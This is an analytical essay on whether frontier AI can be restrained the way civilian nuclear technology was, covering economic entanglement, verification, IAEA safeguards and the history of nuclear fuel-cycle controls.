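# Economic Entanglement and Restraint: Frontier AI Compared with Civilian Nuclear Power

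## The argument that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear technology

Nearly every state has accepted limits on what it may do with nuclear technology, and most let international inspectors check their compliance. People who want comparable limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often take these arrangements as their model. A common objection is that AI's economic entanglement will keep states from the restraint they showed with nuclear technology. Restraint here means a state's acceptance of a limit on developing or selling a technology, whether by its own choice, by agreement or under threat. Economic entanglement is the degree to which ordinary economic activity depends on the same technology that the limit would restrict. Those who raise the objection argue that civilian nuclear power was a fairly small industry that could run apart from weapons work, whereas advanced AI is spreading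 into every kind of work and has no separate military branch to cut off.

The nuclear limits rest largely on an agency and a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the agency also inspects civil sites, such as power plants and research reactors, to ensure that states without nuclear weapons do not move material into military use. This accounting and inspection is called safeguards. The treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had expected that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973,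 and that the United States and the Soviet Union entered a tacit partnership to prevent it.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's founders, was an early proposal to copy this for AI. It called for "something like an IAEA" with power to inspect any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources, require audits and restrict deployment. The Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado (2026), in *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, relayed a report that Altman, one of the three, had laid out three possible futures to OpenAI staff and seemed to favour the one with an IAEA-style body. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, count nuclear weapons among the global risks the world has already governed. In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body with the narrower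 job of setting containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keeping a register of incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* by the news agency Report (2026).

Governments have agreed to much less on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China arranged a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has any means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

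### Reactors, AI models and deterrence

A power reactor splits uranium or plutonium atoms in a controlled chain reaction and turns the heat into electricity. Its fuel cycle runs from uranium mining through enrichment and use in the reactor to the storage or reprocessing of the spent fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a low level for most power reactors and a high level for weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

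Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of developing them. Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs it for users, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both need compute, which means specialised chips and the computing work done on them.

Deterrence means that a state holds back because it expects a response that would leave it worse off. Between nuclear powers, it usually takes the form of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns a state that seeks dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might get there through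 an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Rivals would have reason to stop such a project whether or not it worked, since success would put them at the winner's mercy and a loss of control would endanger everybody. They would therefore sabotage it, starting with espionage and covert tampering and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and even strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position. They also want rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services, which assumes that rivals can identify them.

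### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs like this:

1. States could permit civilian nuclear power while forbidding the steps that lead to a bomb. They cannot divide AI in that way, because the same models, methods and chips serve civilian and military ends.
2. Civilian nuclear power was economically modest. AI is central to the economy, or soon will be.
3. A limit on AI therefore costs a state more than a limit on nuclear technology did.
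4. An AI project that threatens other states looks, from outside, like a commercial one.
5. Deterrence can therefore demand less of a state's AI projects than it could of a nuclear weapons programme.

The popular version of the argument, from *Look to the Skies* in the newsletter Regroup Playbook, is that nuclear technology was "behind locked doors from day one", whereas AI is "already woven into daily life".

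The third premise is a conclusion that depends on both of the first two. If states could forbid the dangerous part of AI and keep the rest, the economic value of the rest would hardly matter. States could also give up AI entirely with little loss if it had little economic value, even if the dangerous part couldn't be separated from the rest. The deciding factor is the cost of compliance, which is the value a state gives up by accepting a limit, minus the value of the best substitute still available to it.

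The fourth premise builds on the first but is a distinct claim, because how widely a technology spreads through both sectors is separate from how easily an outsider can tell its uses apart. Two activities can share equipment and still look different to an observer. The fifth premise depends on both the third and the fourth. A threatened state complies only if it expects compliance to hurt it less than the punishment would, so a more damaging demand requires a heavier threat. A rival that cannot identify the dangerous project must either demand a halt to harmless projects as well or accept that it cannot check compliance.

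The argument also assumes that states accepted nuclear limits because the limits demanded little of them and left civilian power alone. Another explanation is the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* (RWTH Aachen University, 2024) calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. A third is that the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. If fear or superpower interest was the main reason, then the greater sacrifices required by AI limits make restraint less likely but do not rule it out. It would depend on how frightened governments were.

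### Who makes the argument, and on what grounds

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025), a working paper, states the first three premises most starkly. It treats AI development as a coordination failure in which every state and company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would do better by slowing down together. To show that AI is a harder case than earlier ones, Dasdan compares it with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and ranks it worst on every one.

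| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Military only, limited | Military, high | Military and economic, extreme |
| Dual use | Separable to some extent | Separable (enrichment) | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Reputational costs | High (taboo) | High (stigma) | Low (prestige) |
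| Entry barriers | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time scale | Decades of warning | Decades of warning | Years of warning |
| Economic and military convergence | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

Dasdan considers the inseparability of military and economic AI the decisive barrier to restraint, because "stopping military AI requires stopping economic AI, which is suicidal for a nation's productivity". He adds that commercial competition would still drive AI forward even if states settled their military rivalry, and that governments' military needs would push firms on even if the firms agreed to slow down.

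The table's uniform result across all eight rows is weaker evidence than it appears. Three of the rows (strategic value, dual use and convergence) record much the same fact, that AI has both military and commercial uses. The nuclear column describes weapons while the AI column describes a whole technology, so the comparison omits nuclear power stations except where Dasdan remarks that they "proved separable", which is the point in dispute. His prose is also more cautious than his table, granting nuclear programmes only "some separability" and nuclear weapons a mixture of stigma and prestige. The decades of "warning" are the gap between a technology's emergence and its control, 1942 to 1968 in the nuclear case, which measures how slowly states acted rather than how much notice they had. Although the table lists AI as unobservable, he accepts that regulators could in theory enforce limits by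 tracking chips and data centres, but expects this to become less effective as better algorithms need less hardware. The paper is a single author's preliminary draft, written with AI assistance, and its credibility depends on its reasoning.

Dasdan argues that his result holds even if AI brings only modest productivity gains, because no firm can forgo a small advantage that its competitors take. That is plausible for a firm or state that holds back alone. But if the gains are modest and an agreement also binds its rivals, each party gives up little, and restraint is not "suicidal". The third premise therefore holds only if the economic stakes are large or some rivals escape the limit.

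In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reach a similar verdict on the nuclear model by a different argument. They first argue that AI is more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in nearly every sector, most of them commercial or at least remote from weapons. This supports the second premise and part of the first.

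Horowitz and Kahn next consider whether a limit on AI would hold at all, apart from its economic cost. In their essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, they call the non-proliferation regime essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them, and plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, whose supply is dominated by a handful of firms: Nvidia in design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that TSMC depends on. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this is enough. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have every incentive to catch up, and more efficient algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. A trained model is also software, so anyone who has it can copy it. The argument is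 weakened, however, by the fact that plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured goods too. The nuclear cartel therefore also had to control plants and know-how, and the contrast with chips is one of degree.

Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the strategic value of AI rises continuously with its performance, whereas the value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a state has them at all, since even a crude bomb changes its standing. This bears on the fourth premise, because a technology that improves by degrees offers no obvious moment at which a commercial project becomes threatening. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might bring such a moment, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

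People who make this argument disagree with those who want nuclear-style arrangements, partly about what the limit should cover. OpenAI's founders wanted inspection only above a high capability threshold, with no licences or audits below it. Hendrycks and colleagues direct their threats at bids for dominance. Both proposals assume that AI can be divided by level of capability, even if it can't be divided into civilian and military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the second premise, since they expect national economic power to come to depend on access to AI chips, but they still compare the strategic importance of those chips to that of uranium.

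Horowitz and Kahn still think AI can be governed by building on standards bodies and existing regulators. Their examples include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Criticism of the nuclear model has continued since. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

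### What the comparison is still good for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She grants the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus on its risks. But she argues that most scholarly uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike.

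AI governance researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy and look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) adapts mutual assured destruction. In another reviewed model, which combines the nuclear security dilemma with the economics of patent races, spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging earlier deployment. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to preserve American dominance. One reviewed study infers that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Because statesmen once seriously discussed such a plan, equally drastic proposals for AI are easier to raise. The briefing paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International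 Affairs (FIIA), also finds nuclear arms control concepts useful for AI policy, including the warning that an unrestrained race spreads unsafe technology.

Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI, so her review is a better guide to how scholars use the comparison than to how many reject it. Her defence also does little to refute the five premises, since someone could accept all of them and still learn from the Baruch Plan. But a few of the works she covers do contest them. Baker argued in a 2023 study that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has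 no close nuclear parallel. Hickey, writing in 2024 about the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, argues for making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. If that is feasible, the fourth premise describes how people currently build AI systems, which could change.

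## Two ways in which civilian and military uses can be mixed

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit many of them, including warships, long-range missiles and nuclear technology. The label "dual use" therefore explains little about which limits succeed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The paper concludes that military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart for both nuclear technology and AI, but that the two technologies differ in integration.

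### Distinguishability and integration

Scholars of international relations had long argued that arms control is easier when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe apply the same idea to civilian and military uses, and judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical properties. Heavy guns and armour set a warship apart from a cargo ship, whereas some lethal biological agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses as well.
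- Development pathway. Military work may need its own equipment and production methods, or it may share them with civilian work until a late stage.
- Deployment. In the 1970s, underground missile silos at isolated ranges looked nothing like the above-ground launch pads of the space programmes.
- Speed of conversion. The longer a state needs to turn civilian equipment into a weapon, the more time its rivals have to notice.

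Integration has two attributes, which come from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of each additional unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread. Small drones are highly integrated by both measures because commercial competition made them cheap and armies and firms found many uses for them. A technology can also be more integrated in one sector than in the other. Armies use artillery for many kinds of missions, while its civilian uses are limited to jobs such as avalanche control.

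Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. If military and civilian work look alike, a state can pass off banned military work as civilian, so its rivals need better intelligence or on-site inspections to detect cheating. Integration determines how much harm this scrutiny does. Suppose two states limit armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors could learn how the other side makes its unarmed military drones, which plants to bomb in a war and how its firms build their best commercial components. This disclosure problem arises even when both states intend to comply.

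*Dual Use Deception* combines the two measures in a grid, given here with one example for each combination:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range missiles after 1970: rivals can check from a distance, and inspectors would learn little else | Nuclear technology: rivals need inspectors, but the inspectors learn little else |
| High integration | Warships: inspectors would learn too much, but rivals can manage without them | Satellites after 1970: rivals need inspectors, and the inspectors would learn too much |

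Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone", because they expect states to reject most forms of arms control there.

### Evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some changed character over time and count more than once, which gives 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, often from declassified intelligence reports and records of negotiations. They rated both measures as high or low, then examined whether states reached an agreement, how they monitored it and what their negotiators worried about.

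Sixteen of the 29 episodes concern technologies that are easy to distinguish and widely used. States often limited these technologies but kept inspectors out or restricted where they could go. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleship tonnage without any inspection, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. They produced only one arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system and which the Soviet Union violated. Some episodes are not evidence for or against the theory, such as the treaties restricting airships and railway guns, which victors imposed on a defeated country.

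Rockets make a better test, because the same two governments first failed to agree on missile limits and later succeeded. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on long-range missiles.

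Other scholars credit better spy satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the improvement to visible differences between the rockets. They accept that the Cuban missile crisis and approaching nuclear parity made both governments more eager for a deal. They claim only that this eagerness would not have been enough while the rockets looked the same.

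### How satellites entered the dead zone

Satellites were the opposite case. In the 1960s a few government agencies used them for a few tasks, and American analysts could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for from its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification. US officials had considered inspecting launches but decided their own intelligence would be enough. They also feared the Soviet Union would ask to inspect American reconnaissance launches in return.

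During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and Soviet analysts worried that the US Space Shuttle might attack satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The American and Soviet armed forces also came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting during this period. Commercial operators began selling satellite services to shipping companies, surveyors and many other customers.

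The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. A 1984 Reagan administration report to Congress described both the detection problem and the disclosure problem. Spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons, which made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. Letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft might help, but could expose military secrets and harm civilian uses of space.

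Vaynman and Volpe challenge the usual explanation for the failure, the collapse of détente. They point out that the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while their talks on satellites were making no progress. In the late 1980s the two governments designed elaborate inspections for missiles and again failed to agree on space. The comparison is persuasive because the political relationship was the same in both sets of talks.

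It is harder to say how much of the failure came from the spread of satellites through the economy. Within about a decade, satellites became harder to distinguish, more useful to armies and more common in commerce, so we cannot tell from this case which change caused the failure. The 1984 report gave more weight to military secrets than to commercial ones. The United States also had a motive to stress the difficulties in the report, since it was developing an anti-satellite weapon and tested one successfully in 1985.

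### Why states could accept nuclear inspectors

Nuclear technology scores low on all four attributes of distinguishability. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce material for power stations or bombs, and a weapons programme can follow the same steps as a civilian one until its final stage. US officials knew this long before the NPT, and a 1963 intelligence estimate described the early steps towards a plutonium bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Dasdan's ranking of technologies lists nuclear weapons as separable from civilian uses and does not account for this difficulty.

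The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade most states to acquire nuclear weapons but allowed them the whole fuel cycle, provided that they let the IAEA inspect their activities. One US official explained in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but could seldom determine what went on inside it.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept such close inspection because nuclear technology has so few uses. It produces electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and operators usually keep it separate from other activities for safety and security. An inspector with full access to a country's reactors would learn little about its tanks, aircraft or other industries. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA stronger powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, but still confined them to nuclear sites. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted one of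 the most intrusive inspection systems ever devised, but refused any limit outside its nuclear programme.

West Germany's objections to the NPT are evidence of how one government saw the risk. In March 1967 a US State Department memorandum reported a West German fear that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from the nuclear industries of Western countries without the bomb. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the West Germans raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack. To calm the remaining fears of industrial espionage, President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA as well.

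A weakness of this evidence is that it relies on what West German officials did not say. The episode also shows that trade secrets caused friction even in an industry with few links to the rest of the economy.

If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states could tolerate inspection because nuclear technology had a narrow role, whether or not its civilian uses were easy to tell from its military ones. But a technology with a narrow role can still have great economic value. A country that drew all its electricity from reactors would still score low on integration, because generating power is a single use. The theory therefore does not directly support the premise that states accepted nuclear limits because civilian nuclear power was worth little.

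### The forecast for AI

In the conclusion of *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings to check compliance. But AI is also likely to become part of many weapons and commercial products, so states will fear that even a limited look at their algorithms would reveal secrets about all of them.

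They suggest that states should limit how they use such a technology rather than whether they possess it. Some older agreements work this way. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production or possession. The SALT treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's means of verification, which many people read as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites, but both sides could still build anti-satellite weapons.

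Limits on behaviour would leave most civilian development alone, avoiding the intrusive inspection and much of the economic sacrifice. But, as Vaynman and Volpe concede, other states can respond only after a violation has done its damage. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks or strikes by autonomous drones. Such limits would do little against the bids for superintelligence that concern Hendrycks and colleagues, because a rule about how a state uses such a system would come too late.

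### How far the forecast can be trusted

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the technologies they studied. Their rules exclude components, means of production and technologies that enable other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. In an appendix, they briefly rate a few of the excluded technologies and classify semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and railways as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits any of these four, but Vaynman and Volpe do not count this as support for their argument, because states had little to gain from such limits. Their forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation from weapons such as drones and anti-satellite systems.

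The ratings also depend on judgement, because a coder has to weigh several attributes and then choose between high and low. For example, Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish, even though Pakistan developed one largely in secret alongside its aircraft production.

A more serious difficulty is that chemicals and biotechnology receive identical ratings but are classified differently. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and integration is low in the military but high in the civilian economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the same cell as nuclear technology and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They decided by asking whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in the negotiations. This makes the theory partly circular, because the negotiations it should explain helped determine where each case belongs.

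Chemical manufacturers supply nearly every part of the economy and sell goods worth $3–4 trillion a year, yet they accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which allows international inspectors into commercial plants. Their own governments had long inspected them, and their technology was mature enough to hold few valuable secrets. The treaty also let plants cover sensitive equipment and lock up data before inspectors entered. Biotechnology firms, which were competing through new, unpublished research, fought inspection, and attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

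High civilian integration alone does not make inspection impossible. AI companies currently resemble biotechnology firms more than chemical manufacturers, because they compete through unpublished methods and have little experience with government inspectors. AI also seems likely to have far more military uses than chemical weapons did. But chemicals have a low military rating because they are defined narrowly, leaving out the fuels, explosives and resins that every army depends on. A similarly narrow definition of AI, covering only the development of the most capable models, might lower its rating too, although the finished models would still have many uses.

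In *Proving the Negative*, the Canadian university official Mark Daley (2026) applies the theory to something close to this narrower target, an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. The data centres involved share features with both missile silos and biotechnology laboratories. Their size and heavy power use help rivals to find them, but the same data centre may serve both commercial customers and the armed forces, and records that prove compliance could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Daley proposes "filterability", a design that would separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the inspectors had kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

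Daley also gives politics a larger role, noting that the talks on verifying the biological weapons ban broke down over biodefence and export controls as well as commercial secrecy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. If governments can change how much verification they consider adequate, the obstacles to an AI agreement are less fixed than "insurmountable" implies. But opponents of an agreement can also keep asking for more certainty.

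The theory also largely leaves out the main economic objection to limits on AI, which is that states would lose the value of the technology. The economic damage Vaynman and Volpe consider is inspectors stealing trade secrets. Economic entanglement can therefore obstruct restraint in two ways, and either can occur without the other. Daley's agreement would let both countries keep training models, so they would lose little output, but it would still expose their secrets. A state might also reject a limit because its economy needed the technology, even if it had no fear of inspectors.

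Germany's disarmament after the First World War shows how economic value can limit arms control even when secrecy is no obstacle to inspection. The Treaty of Versailles gave Allied inspectors access to German industry, and Germany had no power to refuse them. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Germany argued that it needed its machinery to pay reparations, and the Allies wanted the money, so they too had a reason to spare the factories. The inspectors also struggled to separate machines for making weapons from machines for general use, and much of the machine-tool industry survived. They had to keep returning for surprise visits, and one firm still produced artillery under cover of railway work.

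## How far nuclear power could be kept apart from weapons

The argument's first premise is that states could permit nuclear power while forbidding the steps that lead to a bomb. How separable the two are depends on the stage of the fuel cycle. A country can run its reactors on purchased fuel without gaining the means to make a weapon, but if it makes its own fuel, the same plant could also supply material for a bomb.

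### From the mine to the spent fuel

Natural uranium cannot be used as an explosive because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A country can mine uranium and sell it abroad without coming much closer to a bomb. But every weapons programme needs uranium, so mining still matters to anyone who wants to prevent one.

Nuclear power and weapons first overlap at enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons material typically contains about 90%. Arms-control analysts commonly estimate that producing reactor-grade uranium takes about 70% of the enrichment effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, because most of the work is removing uranium-238 and most of that removal happens early on. A state with an enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel therefore has a long head start toward weapons material, even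 if it has only ever made fuel.

Reactors are easier to separate from weapons if someone else enriches the fuel. The most common type, the light-water reactor, runs on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Miller (2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*) counted thirty-one countries with working nuclear power programmes but only twelve that made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water give their owners more independence because they can run on natural uranium, and engineers have generally considered them better for producing weapons plutonium. France chose a gas-cooled graphite design for this reason and used it for both electricity and bombs.

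All these reactors produce plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. Miller notes that even the plutonium from light-water reactors is usable in weapons. But the spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and nobody can make a bomb from the plutonium until a reprocessing plant has extracted it. A state can store its spent fuel or send it back to the supplier without losing any of the electricity, though if it keeps the fuel, it may be able to reprocess it later.

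Reprocessing has a civilian purpose, since operators can put the plutonium into new fuel and reduce their waste. But the plutonium can also be used in weapons, whatever the plant was built for. The civilian case is weak for a country with few reactors. Sweden, which considered building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, found that a reprocessing plant would make no economic sense for its power programme before 1975.

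A state can run reactors without enrichment or reprocessing, but either kind of plant would also give it a route to weapons material. Suppliers have tried to base policy on this difference. American law requires a formal cooperation agreement before firms may export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). Under the strictest version, known as the "Gold Standard", the buyer also promises not to enrich or reprocess. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary (2012) judged that Washington had "hardly been 'steadfast'" in discouraging fuel-making. Buyers have also resisted. Saudi Arabia, for example, has sought an agreement that would let it enrich.

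### The dividing line of 1946

American officials and scientists tried to distinguish safe nuclear activities from dangerous ones before anyone had built a nuclear power station. The State Department published their work in 1946 as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal chaired the board of consultants that wrote it. The board included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

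The board rejected inspection as the sole means of control because it thought inspectors could not police rival nations that were all running dangerous plants. It wanted an international authority to run those plants itself. The board considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, even if a state would need other plants to complete the weapon. These problems were obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning the plutonium or uranium into a weapon.

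| Open to nations and private firms | Reserved for the international authority |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Enrichment |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
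| | Research on atomic explosives |

Power reactors were a marginal case. The board could class some of them as safe only if dangerous reactors made their fuel, and those reactors would also generate power. It estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. The board did not want to extend the monopoly to the other half because that would have disrupted American industry, and it feared that the resulting irritation would cost the scheme its political support.

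The safe half depended on denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element to spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable as fuel. Chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes, so a state would need a large, technically difficult plant to recover the explosive. The board thought a state that seized the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to produce a few weapons.

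Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic energy harmless. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the report came out, the State Department issued a correction by twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer, from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. They wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. They thought a state would probably need one to three years to build a plant to reverse it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but it might already have such a plant in secret. They considered it unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They added that denaturing would make some materials much less effective in a weapon but would not rule out their use.

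Later experience weakened the hope further, though more for plutonium than for uranium. Low-enriched reactor fuel is in effect denatured uranium, and it is still a real barrier for a country that cannot enrich. That barrier has become less reliable as enrichment has become easier to hide. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build gas centrifuges, the machines now used for enrichment, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. Plutonium has no equally good denatured form, because even the mixture of isotopes from an ordinary power reactor can be used in a weapon. The board had warned that its line would move, writing that "it will not stay fixed".

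### What inspectors can establish

The board also wrote that the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves, but this was too pessimistic. The NPT let nations do so under inspection. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) reports that thirty-one countries had some ability to enrich or reprocess between 1939 and 2012. That figure overstates how many came close to a bomb, because it includes countries with a single small experimental plant. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built them and gave them up.

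Safeguards rely on accounting for nuclear material. A state declares what it has, and IAEA inspectors check its records against their own measurements, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" soon enough for other states to respond. The IAEA sets this quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly the amount a state might need to make a first bomb.

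"Soon enough" depends on how much work it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A country that stockpiles separated plutonium, rather than having only reactor fuel, therefore cuts its neighbours' warning from months to weeks.

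Accounting works best for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods. In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, inspectors must rely on measurement, and even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. If a reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and other checks reduce the risk that someone could exploit this uncertainty, but they cannot remove it. Inspection is therefore weakest at the plants where civilian and military uses are hardest to separate.

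Inspectors can confirm that declared material is where it should be, but finding an undeclared plant is much harder. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysis then detected the plutonium production, but indicated that North Korea had probably already made enough for one or two bombs.

Safeguards also cannot establish what a government will want in ten years. A member of the NPT may accumulate material under inspection and then withdraw from the treaty at three months' notice. North Korea left the treaty and later tested a bomb in 2006. No state had acquired nuclear weapons while a member, according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral thesis. That is a strong record, though states that want a bomb have good reason to stay out of the treaty.

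### India's research reactor

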